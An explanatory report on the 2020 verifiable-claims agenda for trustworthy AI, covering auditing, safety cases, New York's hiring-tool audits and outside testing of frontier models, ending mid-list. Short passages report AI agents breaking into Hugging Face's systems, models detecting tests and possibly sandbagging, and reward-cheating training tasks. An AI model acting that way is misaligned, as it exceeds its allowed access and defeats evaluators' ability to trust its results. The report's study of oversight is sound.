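# The 2020 Verifiable Claims Agenda for Trustworthy AI Development

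## What did the 2020 report propose, and why was it written?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a policy report on how outsiders might check what organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems say about their own work. Its 59 authors, who listed 30 institutional affiliations between them, published it in April 2020. The report focuses on verifiable claims, which are statements that are precise enough to be falsified and that people can support or dispute with evidence and arguments. The authors recommended ten mechanisms for supporting such claims. They defined a mechanism as any process, system or approach that produces evidence about behaviour, in this case the behaviour of AI developers. They considered only claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy.

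### The trouble with ethics principles

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published many statements of AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them and found that 88% dated from after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them. Issuers who endorsed the same principle also disagreed about what it required. On transparency, some wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or name whoever was responsible for it.

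Brundage and colleagues wrote that over 80 AI organisations had stated the principles they would follow in developing AI. This is a loose description, because private companies issued only 19 of the documents that Jobin and colleagues gathered. Government agencies issued 18, and universities, professional societies, a federation of trade unions and a political party wrote some of the others. Still, the collection included statements from Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and DeepMind, which were among the firms whose conduct people most wanted to check.

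By the end of April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, had listed more than 160 AI ethics guidelines in its inventory. *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020), by Haas and Gießler, reports that only ten of them had practical enforcement mechanisms. Even the guidelines of the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers, had little effect at Facebook, Google and Twitter, although many engineers at those companies were IEEE members.

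Critics called this "ethics washing". According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the term for companies that keep an ethical debate going to postpone or prevent legislation. He had been a member of the 52-member expert group that drafted the European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In an *Expert commentary* carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. By the end of 2019, the phrase had appeared in headlines such as MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019).

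Brundage and colleagues made a narrower complaint than Metzinger did. Even when a developer sincerely holds its principles, a customer or regulator cannot tell it apart from one that does not, because the evidence is inside the company and the principles are usually too general to test. Both developers are then suspected of ethics washing, and the honest one may have no good way to answer. Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on a whole infrastructure of technologies, norms, laws and institutions, and would be foolish to rely on a manufacturer's publicity.

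The report also presents the problem as questions that particular people might ask. How can a user know whether a translation service's privacy claims are true before giving it sensitive documents? How can a regulator trace the steps that led to a crash by a self-driving car? How can an academic study a very large system without enough computing power? And how can an AI developer know that its competitors are following good practice and not cutting corners?

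### How the report was made

The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, which brought together people from universities, industry laboratories and civil society. Jingying Yang, programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, helped to host the workshop and widen participation in the report, according to the partnership's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*. The report lists 35 workshop participants, but only 14 of them are among its 59 authors, because many attendees did not join the writing and the organisers later recruited people with expertise that the workshop had lacked.

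Five corresponding authors led the work. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger were at OpenAI, and Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield were at Cambridge. Jasmine Wang, of McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, did part of her work on the report while at OpenAI. Ten authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, more than any other organisation. Five listed Google and one listed Intel. Most of the rest came from universities and their research centres, with smaller numbers from think tanks such as the RAND Corporation and one from Adelard, a safety consultancy. None listed Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, DeepMind or a regulator.

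According to a note on the report's first page, each author made a substantive contribution, which could be writing, research or review for a single section, but did not necessarily endorse everything in the report. Only the five corresponding authors endorsed all of it, so the length of the author list is little indication of how much agreement there was.

The organisers had set out to write about trust in AI development generally. External reviewers' comments persuaded them that this was too broad, and they narrowed the scope in stages to verifiable claims. This left out much of what people ordinarily mean by trustworthiness, such as the values a developer holds, whether it consults the communities its systems affect, and what recourse it offers to people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged these omissions and presented verifiable claims as one part of trustworthy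 development.

Specialists drafted the subsections on their own fields, and outside reviewers checked particular portions for clarity and accuracy, but no one formally peer reviewed the whole report. This matters most for the choice of mechanisms, because that choice concerns the report as a whole. The authors picked mechanisms that they knew well and for which the workshop had identified concrete next steps, and they said they were uncertain which claims were most important to verify. The ten mechanisms are therefore a list of what this group thought it could usefully advance in 2020, not a ranking. The authors also surveyed several other mechanisms without making a recommendation about them, including formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification), the algorithmic impact assessments that Canada's government had already adopted, and remote attestation (a cryptographically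 signed proof, sent to a distant party, of what software or hardware is running).

An appendix acknowledges who was missing from the workshop. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and none belonged to trans or non-binary communities. People of colour were under-represented, especially women of colour, even though many had relevant expertise. The authors also wanted more people with disabilities, more people from low-income communities, and a wider geographic, political, philosophical and religious range. These gaps matter because marginalised communities often bear the brunt of harms from AI, as the report notes, so the people with the most at stake in claims about fairness had only a small part in deciding how to check them.

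### The ten recommendations

The authors sorted their mechanisms into institutional, software and hardware ones.

Four of the report's proposals are institutional. A third-party audit is a structured check of a developer's claims or conduct by an independent outsider with access to non-public information. Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system, plan or organisation from an attacker's point of view. A bias or safety bounty is a payment to outsiders who find and report harmful bias or unsafe behaviour in an AI system, modelled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay for security flaws. An AI incident is undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm, and incident sharing means disclosing such cases so that others can learn from them.

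The software mechanisms concern particular systems. An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps taken in designing, training, testing and running a system. An aircraft's flight data recorder serves a similar purpose. Interpretability is research into how a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, produces its outputs. Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques for training or running models while limiting what anyone can learn about the data or the model.

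The report made three hardware proposals. The first was to make better use of secure chips. The main example was the secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. The second proposal was high-precision compute measurement, a detailed account of how much computing power, or "compute", a project used. A central quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The third was compute support for academia, which means giving university researchers enough computing power to test industry's claims themselves.

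| Mechanism | Gap it was to close | Who should do what |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Outsiders cannot see into the development process, so they cannot easily verify claims | Stakeholders should jointly set up a task force to research options for carrying out audits and paying for them |
| Red teaming | Developers struggle to anticipate "unknown unknowns", including weaknesses that malicious actors could exploit | Developers should run exercises and share best practices and tools |
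| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for flaws and report them | Developers should pilot bounties |
| Incident sharing | Developers rarely share incidents, because it is costly to do so alone | Developers should share more information, including through collaborative channels |
| Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable logs of their design, development and operation | Standards bodies, with academia and industry, should develop requirements for safety-critical applications |
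| Interpretability | Claims about "black-box" systems are hard to verify, and researchers disagree on what interpretability means | Developers and funding bodies should support research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Standards for evaluating the techniques are lacking, and so are the skills to use them | Developers should develop, share and use suites of tools that include performance measures against common standards |
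| Secure hardware | Secure enclaves exist only on general-purpose chips, while AI work is moving to specialised ones | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or else establish best practices for secure hardware |
| High-precision compute measurement | Without standards of measurement, claims about computing power are hard to compare or verify | One or more AI labs should estimate a single project's computing power in great detail and report on wider adoption |
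| Compute support for academia | Academics lack the computing power to scrutinise industry's claims about large systems | Government funding bodies should substantially increase funding for it |

Most of the recommendations ask for little. The authors asked for a task force to research auditing options, but did not ask anyone to submit to an audit. A few trial programmes would satisfy the recommendation on bounties, and one laboratory's careful estimate of one project's compute use would satisfy the recommendation on compute measurement. The wording is firmest on red teaming, which developers "should run", and on academic computing, where governments should "substantially increase" their spending. No recommendation has a deadline, a sum of money or a penalty attached.

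The authors were cautious partly because nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems or settled who would pay for the audits. They also doubted that a single standard for compute was workable, and expressly declined to call for uniformly comprehensive reporting because of its costs. They described the report as an incremental step. Because the recommendations are modestly worded, people could carry one out in full and leave claims as hard to check as before. For example, a task force on auditing might meet, publish its findings and disband without a single audit having taken place. Anyone judging the agenda later would therefore need to consider separately whether people did what the authors recommended and whether outsiders can now check what they could not check in 2020.

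The recommendations are also voluntary. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where two of the lead authors worked, described them that way in *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, and none of the ten is a proposal for new legal requirements. The list would do little to allay Metzinger's suspicion that companies talk about ethics to avoid regulation. In the report's conclusion, however, Brundage and colleagues wrote that regulation would be necessary to ensure that developers provide evidence for their important claims. Partnership on AI likewise called the mechanisms insufficient without regulation.

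OpenAI said at the launch that it would "be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future". It did not say which ones or when, so the promise is hard to test by the report's definition of a verifiable claim.

### The 2021 restatement in *Science*

Twelve of the 2020 report's authors, including all five who had led the work, published a follow-up in *Science* on 10 December 2021. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) described the article, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, as a summary and update of the report. This time, two anonymous reviewers commented on the text.

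The article kept seven mechanisms and grouped them by who carries them out. Red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning are meant to improve a developer's internal practice and its handling of user data. Auditing, bounties and incident sharing are meant to give outsiders a reason to evaluate developers and a way to pass what they learn to users. In places the authors were blunter than in 2020. They wrote that audits can contribute to trust only if the auditors are trusted and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. They also suggested that incident sharing could become a regulatory requirement, with anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party in the meantime. By then they could cite some outside progress, including a bounty Twitter offered in July 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm, and a European Union proposal for AI regulation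 that covered incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors.

Avin and colleagues dropped all three hardware mechanisms without giving a reason. These included the only recommendation addressed to governments by name and the only one meant to establish how much computing power a developer had used on a project.

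## What makes a claim about AI checkable, and what would checking achieve?

The ten mechanisms are all ways to produce evidence, but evidence is of little use unless people can say beforehand what would count against a claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore insisted on falsifiable claims. They expected the certainty people can reach to vary from claim to claim, and did not ask for proof.

Formal verification is stricter because it requires proof, though only under stated assumptions. For example, computer scientists might prove that an image classifier will give the same answer for a particular picture as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Nobody could prove this way that a company's engineers never read customers' files, because that claim is about what people do. But access logs, interviews and unannounced inspections could provide evidence for or against it.

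Brundage and colleagues gave six examples of claims that developers might make. The broadest was "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". People disagree about what those interests are, and a company could defend almost any decision as serving them, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the claim. A company's promise to follow its own data-usage rules is much easier to test. If the rules require the company to delete voice recordings after 30 days, a single recording kept for 31 days shows that it broke them.

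Other examples on the list need more work before anyone could test them. The claim that a cloud service is "secure" means little until the developer says whether it means secure against a lone hacker or a foreign intelligence agency. A promise not to sell systems "intended to cause harm" depends on intentions, which outsiders can rarely observe. A promise to report any harmful effects on society is easier to refute than to confirm, because one unreported harm would refute it, but nobody could list every harm to check that the company had reported them all. As worded, some of the six claims therefore don't meet the authors' own definition. The authors recognised the general problem and suggested that vagueness might be the most serious obstacle to verification, ahead of the complexity of AI systems and the speed of their development.

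### Claims, arguments and evidence

Even a precise claim may be too large to test directly. Engineers in safety-critical industries deal with this by writing an assurance case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a top-level claim about a system is true. When the claim is about safety, the argument is called a safety case. Regulators often require one, and may grant a safety certificate only once the argument satisfies them.

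Brundage and colleagues recommended a common way of structuring these documents, known as Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). According to them, it is often the preferred framework in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries. It has three elements:

- **Claims** are statements about a property of the system or of some part of it. A claim that supports a larger one is a sub-claim, and a claim that the authors of the case assert without justification is an assumption.
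- **Evidence** is the material on which the case rests. It can come from the system's design, the way the developer built it, past experience, testing or formal analysis.
- **Arguments** explain why the evidence supports the claim. They can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative.

People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to make a system leak private text, and fail every time. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.03%. But that bound applies to real attackers only if the testers' attempts resemble theirs. In an assurance case, the developer has to state that assumption so that a reviewer can dispute it.

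### A worked example

One question in the 2020 report concerned a user who wants to translate sensitive documents. Suppose the translation company claims that it "keeps users' documents private". The breakdown below is an invented example of how someone might support this claim.

The first step is to make the claim precise. "Private" could mean only that the company does not sell documents to advertisers. More strictly, it could mean that nobody but the user can learn what a document contains once the user submits it. The next step is to divide the stricter claim into sub-claims that different kinds of evidence can support.

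| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Mechanisms that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and the cloud provider cannot read a document during translation | The chip's design, and a signed record showing which software is running on it | Secure hardware |
| The company deletes every copy within 24 hours | Logs of each copy, access and deletion, and an inspection to find out whether the logs are complete | Audit trails, third-party auditing |
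| If the company trains its model on users' documents, the model does not reveal their contents | A training method that limits what the model can retain from any one document, and attempts to extract text from it | Privacy-preserving machine learning, red teaming |
| Attackers cannot get around these protections | Results of simulated attacks, reports from outside researchers, and a record of past leaks | Red teaming, bounties, incident sharing |

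The remaining three mechanisms would help less directly. Interpretability research might show whether the model has stored passages from particular documents. With enough computing power, academics could train a similar model and study how easily it leaks. Detailed compute measurement might help an auditor notice that the company had far more computing power than its declared projects used, which could point to an undeclared project, such as training on customers' files.

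The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. A signed record from a secure chip can be good evidence of what software is running, although researchers have sometimes defeated such chips' protections. Deletion is harder to establish because a log shows only what someone set it up to record, and no inspector can search everywhere for a forgotten copy. The evidence that a system resists attack is mostly a record of failed attempts, which are reassuring only if the attackers were skilled and had enough time.

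All four sub-claims could be true while the top-level claim was false. This would happen if a court could order the company to hand over documents before it deleted them, a possibility the table omits. Combining sub-claims also increases doubt. If the four were independent and each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 81%.

This is a lot of work for one sentence of publicity, but it lets a user who doubts the company ask whether anyone has inspected the deletion logs, rather than only whether the company is honest.

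### Why checking might reduce corner-cutting

Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting claims about AI to be checkable. First, people whom AI affects deserve to be able to scrutinise it. Second, governments, users and civil society can demand more of developers once they can test what developers say. Third, developers who cannot verify each other's claims may cut corners on safety for fear that the others are already doing so.

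This argument comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time and later co-wrote the report. The paper starts from the fact that careful development takes time and money. If being first to market is valuable, a company that spends less on safety improves its position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut their own spending. The companies may all end up roughly where they started, but with more dangerous products. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by being careless.

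They analysed it as a game between two companies. Each company compares its expected payoffs from being careful and from being careless, given the probability that its rival will be careful. The invented payoffs below show what one company receives in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 8 | 3 |

Two careful companies get 5 each, and two careless ones get 3 each. But a company gains 3 by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Knowing the rival's behaviour for certain would not change this, because a company with a careful rival would still prefer the 8 it gets by cutting corners to the 5 it gets by being careful.

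Suppose customers are less willing to buy an unsafe product, so that cutting corners against a careful rival brings in 4 instead of 8. A company now prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but still prefers to cut corners if it expects its rival to do so. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice if the company is more than 75% confident that its rival will be careful too. Checking can then work without any penalty, because the company needs only that assurance. Askell and colleagues regarded such problems as easier to solve than those in which cutting corners is always the better choice.

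In the original game, checking has to deter companies from cutting corners, so they must lose something when caught. Suppose a company gains 3 by cutting corners and loses 10 if caught. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected loss is 2, and the company still gains overall by cutting corners. At 40%, the expected loss is 4, and it does not. Checking therefore deters only when the chance of detection exceeds 30%, the gain divided by the loss. If the company would lose only 2, or nothing, when caught, even certain detection would not deter it, because the loss would be smaller than the gain.

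Vague claims weaken deterrence too, because they make it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose inspectors catch 40% of the companies that cut corners but also wrongly accuse 15% of those that do not. Cutting corners then raises a company's chance of being penalized by only 25 percentage points, which is too little to deter it in this example. Askell and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in their model, which assumes that each company fully understands what the other is doing. In practice, there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

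Being caught can have consequences other than a fine. Askell and colleagues suggested public criticism, lost sales, legal penalties and preferential access to new computing hardware as possible incentives. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also retaliate by dropping their own precautions. But official sanctions may matter, as a comparison of two industry schemes by Askell and colleagues suggests. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects its own plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the American chemicals industry's self-regulation programme. The researchers thought this might be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. Two cases are too few to establish this, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

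The argument depends on some advantage in moving first. Askell and colleagues conceded that there may be none, since later entrants can learn from a leader's mistakes, and they left open whether AI companies would face a collective action problem.

By 2026, OpenAI was describing its position in much the same terms. It had suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI had a reason to stress the disadvantage, since it was arguing for common standards at the time. Still, this is the situation of concern in the 2019 paper, where a company takes precautions without knowing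 whether its rivals will do the same. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI had also argued in September that international standards could solve collective action problems and provide shared definitions of good evidence.

### Three limits

In their conclusion, Brundage and colleagues conceded that verifiable claims would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly, and gave three reasons.

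**Narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones.** Testers can establish how a system scored on a particular safety test more easily than whether it is safe, which is what people want to know. In the translation example, an outsider could confirm which software was running on a chip long before confirming that documents were private. This limits deterrence, because a company facing strict checks on one measure may put less effort into others.

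Even a narrow claim can be impossible for outsiders to check. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed basing limits on AI capabilities partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and published figures for its own models. InfoCom, citing the news site TechCrunch, reported that outsiders could not verify the figures because they came from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

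**People may not check claims even when they can.** Users may say they value privacy but still choose a service for convenience or brand loyalty. Brundage and colleagues added that consumers should not bear the burden of demanding evidence. In the deterrence example, the detection rate is the chance that someone looks multiplied by the chance that they find the problem. If inspectors check half of all companies and find half of the violations there, the detection rate is 25%, below the 30% that the example requires. The report's proposals for auditing and bounties would help because they give particular people a reason to look.

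**Exposure may bring no correction.** When evidence shows that a developer's claim is false, the people harmed may be unable to do anything about it. The report raises this concern particularly for marginalised communities, which often lack the political power to resist technologies that hurt them. This is the case in which a developer faces no penalty for being caught, so more evidence does not help. It is the most serious of the three limits for the report's agenda, because the ten mechanisms mostly produce evidence and do little to penalise anyone. To fill this gap, the report favours regulation that would limit the use of AI where safeguards are inadequate and give consumers more alternatives.

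Some of that regulation now exists. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. In September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026). Mandatory rules could make false claims costly, but only if authorities enforce them with penalties larger than the gains from cutting corners.

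### Safety cases for frontier AI

The 2020 report mentioned assurance cases as a framework for auditors and discussed them in an appendix, but none of its ten recommendations asked developers to write one. The idea has since spread among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that these companies should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on AI safety and law at the University of York, reported in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases had entered developers' safety policies and international research agendas by March 2026. They thought the foundations of these AI safety cases needed rethinking.

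OpenAI took up the idea after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well when a model attempts tasks. It also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence about how its models behaved, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August.

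In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is stricter in one respect than requiring a safety case before release, because a model can do damage while it is still in training. But OpenAI described full safety cases only as an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

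The guidelines cover alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the details. Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models can tell that they are being tested. They should use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes (closed computing environments) meant to contain them. They should also store tamper-proof records of what agents do and set up monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside the company or to customers.

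Several of these practices resemble mechanisms from 2020, especially red teaming and audit trails. In CAE terms, they would mostly supply evidence. Unalterable records help show that nobody edited the account of what happened, but not that the run was safe. To show that, a developer would also need to state what level of risk it considers acceptable and argue that the safeguards keep the run below it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that OpenAI's approach would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice.

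By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI also said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That decision is some evidence that internal findings can change what the company does, even at a commercial cost.

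The reviewers OpenAI names, however, are its own. Its November post says that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the advisory group consists of company leaders and recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject. In the industries from which Brundage and colleagues took the idea of a safety case, independent reviewers usually challenge the case, and a regulator can refuse a certificate if the argument is weak. A case that only the developer judges may well improve the developer's decisions, but customers and competitors must still rely largely on the developer's word.

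## Are AI developers now audited by independent outsiders?

Outside organisations now test many of the most capable AI systems, usually with the developer's permission. Few of these tests are audits in the 2020 report's sense, which requires the auditor to see what the developer keeps secret and tell the public whether the developer's claims are true. A tester can report how a model responded to a set of prompts without doing either.

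In 2020, Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons for secrecy. Their files may contain trade secrets, personal data or information that would help someone misuse a system. But a developer can use the same reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor can solve this problem by inspecting the material in confidence and publishing only a conclusion. In the translation example, an auditor could confirm that the company deletes documents without showing anyone else the logs.

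The report described four possible forms of auditing. A government-backed body could audit developers and punish them. Several government agencies could share the work, or private experts could do it. A developer could also audit itself and publish some of the results. Self-auditing is the easiest form to arrange, but it is the least convincing because the developer chooses what to publish.

Auditors also need a reason to be honest. In financial accounting, companies prefer auditors with a good reputation, which gives auditors a reputation to protect. Brundage and colleagues also considered licensing, but doubted that one licence could cover a field as varied as AI. They thought a licence for a narrower specialism, such as the study of attacks that fool AI systems, might work better. They suggested that the audited companies, large firms in the industry or taxpayers could pay for audits,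 but did not settle which should.

### Regulatory markets

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, who later co-wrote the 2020 report, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI to address funding and oversight together. A government would decide what outcome it wants and license private bodies, which would compete to design and carry out the technical checks.

Suppose a government limits the number of serious injuries driverless taxis may cause per million miles. One licensed body might require thousands of hours of simulated driving, while another might install monitoring equipment in every car. Each taxi company would have to choose one of these bodies and pay for its services. The government would count the injuries caused by each body's clients and withdraw the licence of any body whose clients exceeded the limit, without needing to know which method was better.

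Private bodies can hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government can rewrite its rules, but companies may choose whichever body is most lenient. To deter this, Clark and Hadfield rely on licensing, since a body that let its clients miss the target would lose its licence and therefore its business. That works for taxi injuries, which are frequent enough to count, but it would work much less well for a rare disaster, because a lenient body could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong. For such risks, the government would have to judge the quality of the checks themselves, which requires the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

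### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 makes independent audits compulsory for some employers, but not for AI developers. Employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and must post the results and notify candidates. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcement on 5 July 2023, according to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

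The audits are narrow: they cover race and sex, and mainly report the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, however, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still complied.

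For the field study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker might. They did this in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found. They also had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, email the employers in case the students had missed anything, and found two more audit reports this way.

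| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ in other kinds of work.

The researchers could not say whether these figures showed mass disobedience. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them be covered, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An employer with no audit report might therefore be breaking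 the law, or have no such tool, or have decided that its tool does not count. The researchers called this "null compliance". Because outsiders cannot tell how many employers the law covers, they cannot work out what share of those employers comply.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*, a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A plausible reason is that a bad ratio breaks no rule under Local Law 144, but someone suing the employer for discrimination could use it as evidence. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and a lawyer might well advise a client to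 risk it. The field study's data fit this explanation but could not prove it.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

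After interviewing 16 experts and practitioners, Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. It did not clearly define the tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers had to work out what it meant in practice. Auditors also lacked access to information they needed, a problem that matters for AI developers. Most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how the model works. New York put the duty on the companies it had power over, but most of them did not have the evidence.

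### What outside evaluators of frontier models can see

Outside evaluators work with the frontier AI companies that hold the evidence. Three of the best known are METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the team that later became METR test early versions of the model, but not the final one.

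*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of the field and describes practice as of December 2025. Most evaluators then had the same access as any customer. A few got early or privileged access, but even they usually had only "black-box" access, which let them send a model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access, which would let them examine the model's internal numbers, was very limited. Some developers had shown government institutes internal documents and their models' chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

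Outside testers typically get only a few weeks, and sometimes less. Apollo Research received its first test version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the release, according to the system card Anthropic published in February 2026.

What an evaluator can publish depends largely on its contract with the developer. The two negotiate terms case by case, and outsiders rarely see them. Developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and public reporting. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition it said did not apply to its other reports. Developers' own accounts are also incomplete, and some mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers cannot ask those evaluators what they did.

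Even so, the testing has been useful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Customers benefit from those fixes even if no one publishes the details. But the testing doesn't confirm developers' claims for the public, which learns about a problem, if at all, from the company that had it.

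No contract can stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (known as sandbagging), so a clean result is weak evidence even when the evaluator is honest.

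The usual reply is to give evaluators more access. They may find signs that a model is deliberately underperforming if they can examine its internals, and they need not rely on staged tests if they can watch it in ordinary use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend both, along with test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it cannot prepare its models for the questions. These measures should help, although examining internals depends on interpretability research that is far from complete.

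Developers have been more guarded about the purpose of outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says that third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement a company's own expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which lets developers decide when to use them. Governments have begun to address the quality of these assessments. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, though this does not give them a right of access to developers.

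### What would count as an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set a much higher standard. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work in which auditors use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The second task matters because a developer that promised very little can keep every promise and still be dangerous.

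The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The list does not include fairness, one of the four subjects of the 2020 report, so a developer could pass an audit without anyone checking its claims about bias.

The subject of the audit would be the whole company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the developer, and they describe four ways in which this happens:

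- The company has other systems that are riskier than the one the auditor saw, such as a research model that only its staff use.
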